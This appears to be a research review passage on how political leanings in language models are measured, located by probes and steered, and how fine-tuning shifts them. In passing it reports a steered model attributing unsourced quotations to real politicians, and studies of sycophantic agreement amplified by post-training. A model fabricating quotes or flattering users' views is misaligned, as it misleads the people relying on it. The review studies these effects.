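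The share of a measured leaning attributed to the model depends on what the researchers choose to vary. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven models 12 ideological personas and a neutral baseline. The prompt accounted for about 88 percent of the variance in economic positions and 93 percent in social ones, while differences between models accounted for less than 3 percent. In an earlier study they cite, which kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the test, the model accounted for more than 90 percent. Radical personas produce a wide spread of answers by design, so models could still have a default leaning despite the 88 percent figure.

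### Judges with leanings of their own

Many of these studies use a language model to grade answers, and most methods that find thousands of features need one to name the features. If that model leans left, it may treat a left-wing answer as neutral.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judge models to score one left-wing, one right-wing and one balanced text on a scale from −100 (fully right-wing) to 100 (fully left-wing). The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, so the judges rated the balanced text as left of centre. Seven of the eight models then tested scored between 25 and 39. Subtracting 15.5 would lower these scores to between about 9 and 23, which is still left of centre. The size of this correction is uncertain because it relies on a single text, which others might not consider balanced.

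The judges agreed closely, but they could still share a bias. Models can agree with each other more often than people do. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a pair of answers treated opposing views evenly, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85 percent of the time. Adding more votes may not help either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that going from one vote to five raised a small judge's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because the votes shared the same errors. That study covers judging in general, not politics.

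Model judges' ratings can differ from people's. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three judge models correlated at only 0.626 with the average rating from three people, over 100 answers deliberately taken from the condition in which the judges agreed least. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) suggests that such errors are concentrated where the partisan signal is weak. In those cases, models that hadn't been trained on human ratings relied on superficial cues. On strongly partisan topics, models and people agreed about the direction of the link between an article's sentiment and its perceived ideology.

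A constant bias in the judge does little harm when a researcher compares answers before and after steering. If the judge adds 15 points to every score, a drop of 20 points is still measured as 20. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) supports this. Three other models regraded the answers of its models with extra training, and agreed on the direction of 97 to 99 percent of the significant shifts, though not exactly on their size. The bias matters more when a researcher wants to know which answer is neutral, or whether a model is left or right of centre.

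Naming features is probably more vulnerable, because the judge names each feature without a comparison. A left-leaning judge might describe one feature as "balanced discussion of taxation" and its right-wing counterpart as "conservative rhetoric", and a search for political words would then find only the second. The figures above come from grading answers, so they don't show how common this is. A test could give the judge mirrored sets of texts, for and against the same policies, and count how often it gives each side a political name. As a related check, *Poli-Bias* (2026), which studies international conflicts, hid the names of the countries from its judge and found that the scores changed only slightly.

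### Checks for a candidate direction

- Score texts on topics and from countries that played no part in finding the direction, in case it follows a single issue or one country's party vocabulary.
- Compare it with random directions that have the same side effect on neutral text, because any disturbance can change answers that were nearly tied.
- Compare it with a vector for the opposite position, since the Kantian and utilitarian vectors had nearly the same effect.
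- Steer with emotions and tone too. In Mistral, emotions alone moved policy answers.
- If a probe direction steers weakly, try the mean difference before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.
- Report how many questions moved the wrong way, which was almost half in some of Tan and others' datasets.
- Use at least two questionnaires, vary the order of the options and state who is asking. Any of these can change a model's measured leaning.
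- Give the judge balanced and mirrored texts first, and have people rate a sample, because judges that agree with one another can share a bias.

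## Where in the network does political information sit?

Several studies have used labels to find which layers of a model have activations that show political position, and at which layers changing the activations alters what the model writes. These results provide a benchmark for unlabelled methods. A political direction found without labels should sort texts and steer answers about as well as one found with labels in the same model.

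### Reading one attention head at a time

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way and adds its result to the residual stream. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate probe to the output of every head in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it needed 1,024 probes.

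The researchers asked the model for a statement by each of 552 politicians and began its answer with "In 2019, [politician's name] said that". They recorded the heads' outputs at that point, before the model wrote anything. Each probe predicted the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores, which run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers fitted the probes to half of the politicians and tested them on the other half.

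The table shows how well the probes ordered politicians and news outlets, and how closely the slant of the models' writing followed steering strength. All figures are correlations.

| Model | Best head | Best 32 heads together | News outlets | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.854 (layer 15) | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.607 |
| Mistral | 0.846 (layer 16) | 0.864 | 0.764 | 0.396 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 (layer 24) | 0.885 | 0.720 | 0.381 |

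Many heads in layers 10 to 20 reached about 0.8. Vicuna's best head is in a later layer, but a head in layer 14 scored only 0.012 lower, so the exact position of the best head matters little. Non-linear probes did no better overall. With the scores shuffled among the politicians, even the best heads reached only about 0.15.

Party membership alone accounts for much of these correlations. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and every Republican has a higher score than every Democrat, which is close to the truth in this Congress. If r is the rank correlation within each party, a probe that separates the parties perfectly has an overall correlation of

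0.75 + 0.25r

Such a probe would reach 0.75 even if it ordered the members of each party at random. An r of only about 0.42 within each party would raise that to 0.854. The probes therefore seem to pick up some differences within parties, but far fewer than 0.85 suggests.

Kim and colleagues also had the models write as 400 American news outlets and applied the same probes without refitting them. The probes' readings matched analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant fairly well, so the directions aren't specific to members of Congress. They then steered the best heads along these directions while the models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, and had GPT-4o rate each statement's slant. Steering worked in all three models, most reliably on immigration and abortion.

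The probes were less informative about the models' default stance. GPT-4o rated the average unsteered statement from every model as left of centre. When the models wrote general essays on the same nine issues, the probes' average readings were slightly conservative, from 0.048 in Vicuna to 0.143 in Mistral. The two sets of texts came from different prompts, so their slant could differ. A probe's zero also need not be the political centre.

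### How much does a politician's name explain?

The prompts contain little more than a name, so a probe might detect what the model associates with that person, whether or not the model is about to write anything political. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking models to spell the politicians' names backwards. Nourji also fitted probes to 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004, whose scores are based on their votes and calculated in much the same way as DW-NOMINATE. The table gives the correlation for the best head in each case.

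| Politicians and task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021, statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, 1999–2005, statement | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004, statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US Congress, 2019–2021, name backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

In the spelling task, the correlations were close to the 0.75 that party alone could produce. An American politician's name therefore seems to activate something like party membership in the model, even when the task has nothing to do with politics. This link between name and party may account for much of what the probes detected in the original prompts.

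The European results are clearly weaker. The probes did well on American politicians from the same years, so age isn't the main reason. Nourji suggests that English-language training text mentions members of the European Parliament less often, and that the European left-right divide may not match the American one. The study can't separate these explanations.

The same heads tended to predict scores well for both parliaments. When Nourji ranked all the heads in a model by how well they predicted each parliament's scores, the two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Each correlated with the ranking from the spelling task at only 0.48 to 0.62. This is good evidence that political information about Americans and Europeans passes through many of the same heads. It doesn't show that the two kinds of information share a direction, because Nourji fitted separate probes for each parliament, and two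 probes on the same head can have perpendicular directions.

Kim and colleagues tested the American direction abroad. They had Llama 2 write as lawmakers from 411 parties outside the United States and compared the probes' readings with scores based on the parties' manifestos. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Most countries have only a few parties, so the figures for individual countries are uncertain. Still, the labelled probes appear to do poorly in some countries too, so an unlabelled direction that fails on European parties may be no worse than a labelled one.

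### Following party through the layers

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam probed the residual stream of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B instead of individual heads, using the same congressional tweets as *The Neutral Mask*. Tam fitted one probe per layer and measured its AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

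The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, reached 0.935 at layer 18 and then rose slowly to 0.945 near the end of the network. This is compatible with the middle-layer peak for attention heads, because a head's output contains only what that head adds, while the residual stream also contains what earlier layers added. Party can therefore remain readable from the residual stream in late layers even if few late heads add anything new.

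The model used less of this information in its answers than the probe did. When Tam asked it directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the probe's score, but a probe that separates the parties that well should be right about 85 percent of the time with the best cut-off.

Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave a much weaker direction, with an AUC of 0.715 at layer 18. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the probe is also a single direction and reaches 0.935. A simpler explanation, consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's formula, is that the difference of averages gives too much weight to dimensions where tweets differ for other reasons, such as topic.

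### The best layer to read may be the wrong one to steer

A probe can find political information in a layer where that information has little further effect on the answer. Suppose a middle layer adds "this speaker is conservative" to the residual stream, and the next few layers use it to produce an argument against a tax rise. A probe may still read "conservative" perfectly at the last layer, but changing that information there would be too late to affect which argument the model makes.

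In Llama 2, Kim and colleagues found that steering heads in layers 1 to 21 changed the slant of the text, with a correlation of 0.540 between steering strength and slant. Steering heads in layers 22 to 32 had no measurable effect, with a correlation of −0.022, although politicians' positions could be predicted from a head in layer 26 almost as well as from the best head in the model. Tam also chose an earlier layer for steering, layer 18, even though later layers gave a higher AUC, because accurate prediction from a layer doesn't mean that steering works there. Layer 14 seemed too early because the direction had only just become stable there.

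A late layer can also override a stance that is visible earlier. Hu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a version of the tax question and steered it to the right in layers 15 to 25. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activation into word predictions. The most likely next words became negative about taxing the rich, but in the last two layers "subject" replaced them, which could begin an answer such as "This is a subjective question". A probe in the middle of the network could therefore detect a position that never appears in the answer.

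An unlabelled search should cover several middle layers and test each candidate by steering, because steering may do nothing at the layer where left-wing and right-wing texts separate most clearly.

### What steering at layer 18 changed

Tam steered Llama on 150 prompts, pushing its activations by 15 to 30 percent of their length. This reversed the position taken in some completions. The prompt "Medicare for All would" led to a completion about comprehensive insurance for every American after a leftward push, and to one describing the policy as "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward push. Steering also affected some prompts that weren't explicitly political. The recommended places to move were Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a leftward push, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other affordable cities after a rightward one. Advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

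Other examples don't fit a simple left-right axis. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether steered left or right, quoting a Democratic senator in one case and medical associations in the other. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, the leftward text had Barack Obama warning against the idea, while the rightward text explained that a larger court would be constitutional. Tam could find no source for the quotations the model attributed to real politicians. The direction comes from how members of Congress write, so it may reflect a party's style and the authorities it usually cites more than its policies.

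Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either. A prompt about Bernie Sanders led to a plain biography, but "Medicare for All would" still led to a conservative argument. *The Amplifying Mirror* suggests that partisanship may extend beyond this one direction, or that later layers may restore it. The paper gives examples rather than counts across the 150 prompts, so it is hard to tell how often steering had the intended effect.

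### One axis or several?

A probe can separate the parties well even if the model has no single political axis. Suppose the model represents economic and social views along two perpendicular directions, with the left at −1 and the right at 1 on each. If every Democrat in the data is at (−1, −1) and every Republican is at (1, 1), the best probe points along (0.71, 0.71) and makes no mistakes. This single axis comes from the way American parties combine economic and social views. It gives a libertarian at (1, −1) a score of zero, the same as a centrist at (0, 0).

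Hu and colleagues tried to separate these views. They had GPT-4o write a left-wing and a right-wing statement about the event in each of 970 news headlines, using keywords for one of their four dimensions. They then built separate vectors for each dimension in eight models. The correlation of 0.85 between left-wing economics and right-wing civil authority in Llama 3 8B came from layer 8 and was gone by layer 28.

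The separate labels were already in place at layer 8, where the vectors still overlapped, so the labels alone can't have removed the overlap in the later layer. The correlated vectors at layer 8 also came from PCA, and in an early layer the leading component may reflect something other than politics, such as a shared difference in tone. Better evidence for several dimensions comes from statements based on a political quiz and media-bias ratings, which the researchers had not used to build the vectors. In Llama 3 8B, a probe trained on a single left-right label lost accuracy on these statements, while probes trained on separate dimensions stayed accurate.

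Another way to look for several axes is to see which tasks a direction affects. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, built directions with Kim and colleagues' method and used them to steer three models. The first task was to judge whether 240 political statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama 2 to the left made it label more statements conservative, as if its reference point had also moved left. Leftward steering mostly had the same effect on Qwen 2.5, but it mostly made Llama 3.1 label more statements liberal. In both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, the direction of the effect also changed with the number of heads steered.

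The second task was to say whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The models nearly always predicted that the liberal would vote for Biden, regardless of steering. For the conservative, steering worked as expected in Llama 3.1, had little effect in Qwen and had the opposite of the intended effect in Llama 2. Zhang concludes that models store political ideology in several partly separate structures. This may be right, but the prompt already includes the voter's ideology, which nearly determines the answer. Steering along a direction that represents the model's own stance could therefore leave the answer unchanged.

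Llama 2's third task was to rewrite the statements neutrally. Pushing the model left led it to add phrases such as "systemic oppression", while pushing it right made the rewrites more conservative and sometimes incoherent. The direction therefore affects how the model judges and words political text more clearly than it affects how the model predicts votes.

Zhang's later thesis with the same main title, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that a direction learned from text also applies to images in a vision-language model and can steer an image generator. The test images include official portraits of members of Congress, for which the model might only need to recognise the face, much as it only needs to recognise a name in the text prompts.

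*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, examines why further training on one political topic also shifts a model's stance on others. This shift is some evidence that political topics share structure inside the model. A single axis would explain it, but so would several correlated ones. Most likely, the model has a set of related dimensions that American party labels combine into one. A method that uses no political labels and returns separate directions for taxes, abortion and China may therefore describe the model better than one that returns a single left-right line.

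### Has anyone compared labelled and unlabelled directions?

Hu and colleagues made the closest comparison, using three methods on the same statements and models. The table shows how often each method correctly classified new statements as left or right, averaged over the four dimensions, with the best layer chosen for each.

| Model | First principal component | Difference of averages | Labelled probe |
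|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 53% | 75% | 93% |
| Llama 3 3B | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Gemma 1B | 50% | 64% | 92% |
| Gemma 7B | 66% | 87% | 95% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 89% | 95% |

The component did much worse than the probe in every model and was close to chance in four of them. These results are averages across dimensions, and accuracy varied widely from one dimension to another. In Gemma 7B, Hu and colleagues report 94 percent accuracy for the component on diplomatic statements, but only 56 or 57 percent on the other three.

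The PCA method used some label information, which may have hurt its results. If every difference is left minus right, centring removes the average left-right difference. Without labels, the order within each pair would be random, so the average would be near zero and centring would leave the political difference in the data. A fully unlabelled version might therefore do better than the table suggests.

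In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of Llama, with 32,768 features and at most 64 active at a time. An earlier version without this limit had more than 27,000 features active on average. Tam then used labelled data to fit probes to the feature values. At layer 18 these probes reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for probes on the original activations, and near the last layer the two were about equal. Compressing the activations with PCA before training the autoencoder lowered the AUC by roughly a further 0.02 at every layer.

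An autoencoder trained without party labels can therefore preserve most of the information about party. But the probe needed labels to combine thousands of its features. Of the ten features with the most weight, five were active almost entirely on one party's tweets. One Republican feature responded to attacks on the administration over issues such as tax collection and immigration, and one Democratic feature responded to voting rights. Another of the ten responded to heated language from both parties. Someone reading the features without labels might well recognise the Republican and Democratic examples as political, but would still have to find them among 32,768 features.

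None of these studies reports a direct comparison between a direction from a fully unlabelled method and a labelled one in the same model and layer. To make one, a researcher could fit a labelled direction w to congressional tweets, apply PCA or a sparse autoencoder to ordinary text not selected for politics, and compute the cosine similarity between w and each direction the unlabelled method finds. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 131,000 random directions would be about 0.07, so a best match of 0.1 would be unimpressive.

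Cosines aren't enough to compare directions, because two directions can differ and still measure the same thing. In the two-dimensional example based on Sadeghi and Becker's formula, the probe and the difference of averages had a cosine of only 0.75, although both came from the same texts and labels. The researcher should also compare the scores h·u and h·w on new texts, and steer with each direction at strengths that disturb neutral text equally.

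A low match wouldn't necessarily count against the unlabelled direction. If u steers answers about Taiwan but doesn't separate Democrats from Republicans, it may be a political axis that the American labels don't capture. If no single candidate matches w but a few dozen together do, the model probably represents party with many narrower features. Tam's results at layer 18 make the second outcome more likely for Llama 3.1 8B.

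## What does training change when it changes a model's politics?

The studies so far mostly examine finished models. Researchers can also study how a model stores a political stance by changing the stance through training and then looking for what changed inside the model. As few as 200 training examples can move a model's answers to the left or right. Researchers disagree about what such training changes.

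### Three accounts of storage

On the embedding account, training changes the word embeddings, the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer. If training moves the embedding of "capitalism" closer to that of "fascism", every later layer receives input in which the two words are already more alike. On the neuron account, training changes a small share of the neurons in the feed-forward steps.

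According to the surface account, a model learns political distinctions while learning to predict text, and later training mainly changes which of them it expresses. This applies the superficial alignment hypothesis, that "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", to politics. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that vague terms such as "knowledge" have let the hypothesis's critics and supporters argue past each other.

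| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Embedding | Copying the retrained model's word embeddings into the original model also copies the new politics |
| Neuron | Copying a few neurons' activations moves the stance, and freezing those neurons during training prevents the move |
| Surface | The model already makes the political distinctions before the training, and a prompt can bring out much of what the training brings out |

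The accounts can overlap. A surface change has to happen somewhere, and it could happen in a few neurons.

### Word embeddings after Trotskyist training

In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to predict Trotskyist writings word by word. The text had no labels, although a person had chosen it for its politics. Kronlund-Drouault then looked for political change in the embeddings by comparing the distances between pairs of words before and after training.

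| Pair | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin / Marx | 1984 | 2249 | +13% |
| Communism / Authoritarianism | 1523 | 5345 | +251% |
| Fascism / Capitalism | 2199 | 385 | −82% |

All three changes fit the views of Trotskyists, who accuse Stalin of betraying Marx, reject the idea that communism has to be authoritarian, and explain fascism as a product of capitalism. But Kronlund-Drouault describes the words as cherry-picked. Thirty political words make 435 pairs, and some would probably move in a fitting direction by chance. The paper also reports that training moved seemingly unrelated notions in ways the author could not explain.

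The table includes no control text and no repeated runs, so it can't show that Trotskyist ideas caused the changes. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) identifies word frequency as a primary factor in how embeddings change. Trotskyist and anti-communist writings both mention communism and Stalin far more often than ordinary text does. Training a second copy of GPT-2 on anti-communist text would show which changes depend on the author's political position. Kronlund-Drouault mentions a comparison of this kind, in which "communism" and "Stalin" end up further apart after Trotskyist training than after Marxist-Leninist training, but the table doesn't include that pair. In the first version of the paper, Kronlund-Drouault calls the findings on embeddings "scarce".

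The size of the distances is also puzzling. One possible explanation, though only a conjecture, is that a few activations inside the network are extremely large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that many models, including GPT-2, produce a few such values at the first token of a text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. If someone feeds in one word at a time and reads the activations at the last token, a single-token word will have these values and a word that splits into several tokens won't. The distance between two such words could then run into the thousands for reasons unrelated to politics.

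Studies of other tasks suggest that most of the change is unlikely to be in the embeddings. *DeformAr* (2025) compared models before and after training them to recognise names of people and places in Arabic and English. The input embeddings from before and after training had cosine similarities close to 1, while the middle and final layers changed more. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) found that fine-tuning mainly affected the top layers of BERT, an older language model, although a task about sentence structure changed most of the network. Neither study tested training that changes a model's politics, which could have different effects.

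The evidence that unlabelled text can change a model's politics is stronger than the evidence that it does so through word embeddings. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on political text from Wikipedia and another on matching text from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's models. It then measured how often each model adopted the position of the user it was debating. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were relatively more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right. The Wikipedia copy is the kind of control that the GPT-2 experiment lacks. But the study compared only what the models said in conversation, so it doesn't show where in the model the change occurred.

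### Is preference training closer to the surface?

GPT-2 had to predict every word of the Trotskyist texts. Preference training instead uses two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one, π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, β is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

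The loss depends only on how the two answers differ. If both explain a tax competently but reach opposite conclusions, training can lower the loss by changing the model's conclusion without changing its knowledge of taxes. Kronlund-Drouault suspects that preference training therefore acts like a roleplay prompt and changes the model less deeply than training on plain text does. The paper reports that preference training moved fewer word embeddings than plain-text training did, by smaller amounts and in more predictable ways. However, a small change in embeddings could also mean that the training mostly changed later layers.

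How far preference training moves a model's stance depends heavily on the pairs of answers used. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training. They regularly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

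Supervised fine-tuning quickly moved the models towards the stances in the examples, even though neither of the two datasets was designed to teach political views. WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, has mostly neutral answers on these topics. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and this probability came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, has mostly supportive answers, and training on it raised the probability of support by 0.15.

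Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the stances much less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to response pairs that differ more in style than in values. Still, two of the three methods raised support on climate change by 0.20 and 0.27 on one dataset. When the researchers wrote pairs that took opposite sides, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, but PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, barely changed it.

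DPO can therefore change a model's political answers a great deal when the two responses in each preference pair differ politically. The surface account could still be right, because a large change in answers may need only a small change inside the model.

### Neurons that differ between left-trained and right-trained models

Zhang and colleagues looked for that internal change in neurons. They used about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer. For each topic, they trained one copy of a model on the left-wing answers and another on the right-wing ones. They ran the same texts through both copies and gave each neuron the score

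S = √(mean of (a_right − a_left)²)

where a_right and a_left are the neuron's activations in the two copies, and the mean runs over the answer tokens. They kept the highest-scoring 5 percent of neurons for each topic. Neurons on all six lists count as general political neurons, and the others on a topic's list count as specific to that topic. General neurons made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent. Most were in the top layers.

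The two shares add up to 5 percent because the researchers kept 5 percent, so the total doesn't measure how much of a model is political. The overlap between topics is more informative, since about 87 percent of each topic's list appears on all six lists. However, the score uses raw differences, so neurons with large activations could make every list regardless of the training topic. Comparing a copy trained on formal answers with one trained on casual answers would show how many of the same neurons make the list without any political contrast.

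The researchers also tested what the neurons do by recording the general neurons' activations in a right-trained copy and inserting them into the original, left-leaning model while it wrote answers. This moved the model's stance right across topics. Inserting the activations of neurons specific to one topic mainly moved its stance on that topic.

In another test, they trained models on right-wing answers about one topic while keeping the general neurons' output weights fixed. The table shows how far the models' stances moved on the other five topics, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), averaged over the six choices of training topic.

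| Model | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Freezing random neurons gave no such protection, which is good evidence that the selected neurons help spread the shift. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20 percent, which matches the absolute drop of 0.20 to 0.21 on the stance scale in three of the four models. As a share of the original shift, the reduction is 33 to 40 percent.

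That still leaves at least 60 percent of the shift, so training can change a model's politics without changing these neurons' output weights. Freezing more neurons didn't help. When the researchers froze the top 25 percent for each topic, the average shift in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.58, nearly as large as with ordinary training, even though the frozen set included all the original general neurons. If the model's politics were stored mainly in those neurons, freezing them along with others should have worked at least as well. The remaining weights probably changed more to make up for the frozen ones.

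The method depends on political labels for both training and testing. It needs the left-wing and right-wing answers to train the copies, and it uses GPT-4o-mini to classify the models' responses as one or the other, with no neutral option. The models were also prompted to give a response "reflecting a leaning perspective". The scores therefore measure which side a model takes when prompted to take one, and could miss a change in how often it stays neutral.

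### Why training on economics changes answers about race

Political stances may spread from one topic to another because the model already associates those stances with each other. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose without mentioning parties or politicians. Right-leaning answers moved the model's responses on unrelated topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, to the right by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them 0.17 to the left. Responses to non-political control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved.

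The researchers also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt. On new economics questions, this had most of the effect of training. On other topics, it tended to move the responses in the same direction but much less, especially with the right-leaning examples. The original model must therefore already have connected some economic views with views on other subjects, as the surface account predicts. But training also produced extreme responses that prompting didn't, including claims about race and IQ.

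Some of the shift may depend on words more than ideas. When choosing between physical directions, the model trained on right-leaning economics picked options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 54 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the original model and 42 percent for the left-trained one. This seems to support the embedding account, but a model can also link the two senses of "right" in later layers.

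A model's political answers can also change after training for reasons that aren't political. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. Comparing left-trained and right-trained copies, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes shifts that both kinds of training cause, but comparing a model before and after one kind of training, as was done with GPT-2, leaves those shifts in the result.

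### What *The Neutral Mask* measured

Tam tested the surface account by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 prompts about political disputes, historical events, science and everyday subjects such as cooking a steak. Tam recorded the activations at layer 18 and projected them onto the partisan direction fitted to congressional tweets. Positive scores on this direction are Republican.

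| Score | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range of scores was smaller in the post-trained version than in the base version by a factor of 4.4, and the standard deviation by a factor of 3.4. A few prompts strongly influence these figures. The Heritage Foundation prompt alone accounts for about 29 percent of the base version's variance. Without it and the two lowest-scoring prompts, on the ACLU and abortion, the base version's standard deviation would be about 0.18, still two and a half times the post-trained version's.

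The prompt format could also have narrowed the spread. If the post-trained version received each prompt in its usual chat format, the last token would be the same marker every time, which would make the activations more alike. Running the base version with the same format would show how much this matters.

Tam also examined five political features from a sparse autoencoder, including one for attacks on Joe Biden. They were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base version and on none in the post-trained version. Across all the prompts, the post-trained version used 244 different features, compared with 706 in the base version.

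According to this analysis, the neutral answers' Republican scores mostly reflected the autoencoder's training data and the style of the answers. About 68 percent of the average score of 0.169 was a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet in that data. Most of the contribution from individual features came from one that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language, a style more common in the Republican tweets.

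### Did post-training disconnect the politics?

Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output. Tam bases this on steering the base and post-trained versions with individual features on 12 prompts. When Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base version continued a sentence about federal diversity programmes by calling them "a joke", while the post-trained version described what the programmes were meant to achieve. The partisan scores moved by the same amount in both versions, but adding a fixed direction guarantees this arithmetically, so it isn't evidence that the structure survived.

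Post-training seems to have made the model less sensitive to these single features, but "severed" is too strong a word for the change. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushing along the whole partisan direction still changed the post-trained version's answers, for example on Medicare for All. The single features may have been too weak to do the same. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12.

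The claim that the structure survived from the base version also needs a different test. Tam fitted the direction to the post-trained version's activations and notes that the base version's scores therefore can't be read as Republican or Democratic with confidence. Those scores do seem to match the text the base version wrote, which suggests the direction means something similar there. To show that the structure survived, a researcher would fit a direction to the base version and check that it still separates the parties after post-training. Lu and colleagues' comparison of persona components in the two versions of Gemma makes such a result plausible, but it didn't concern politics.

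Even if the direction survived, it could represent the knowledge of party positions that a neutral model also needs, so its survival wouldn't be evidence of a hidden preference. The base version's text doesn't show one consistent preference either. It described Medicare for All as a disaster for the American people, Donald Trump's presidency as a disaster for the environment, and abortion access as a right. The model seems to have continued each opening in whatever voice was likely to come next. On these prompts, post-training mainly stopped it from adopting partisan voices. The examples fit a model that could write in many voices and learned to use a neutral one, rather than a model with a single political view behind a mask.

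Other comparisons find less neutrality. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used politicians' social media posts to measure stances and found that neutral answers rose from 0 to 11.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in Gemma 3 12B, and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent in a Qwen model. Most answers still took a position, so Tam's uniformly neutral texts probably also depend on the open-ended prompts.

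### Which account fits best?

The surface account fits the evidence best, at least for ordinary post-training. The strongest support comes from the experiments where a few examples in a prompt moved GPT-4.1 in the same direction as training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found related evidence in Llama 3.1 8B, whose base version already had the mechanism for agreeing with a user's stated opinion. Post-training amplified the attention heads that carry the opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. If political questions work similarly, post-training could make a model lean further towards the user's side without teaching it any new politics.

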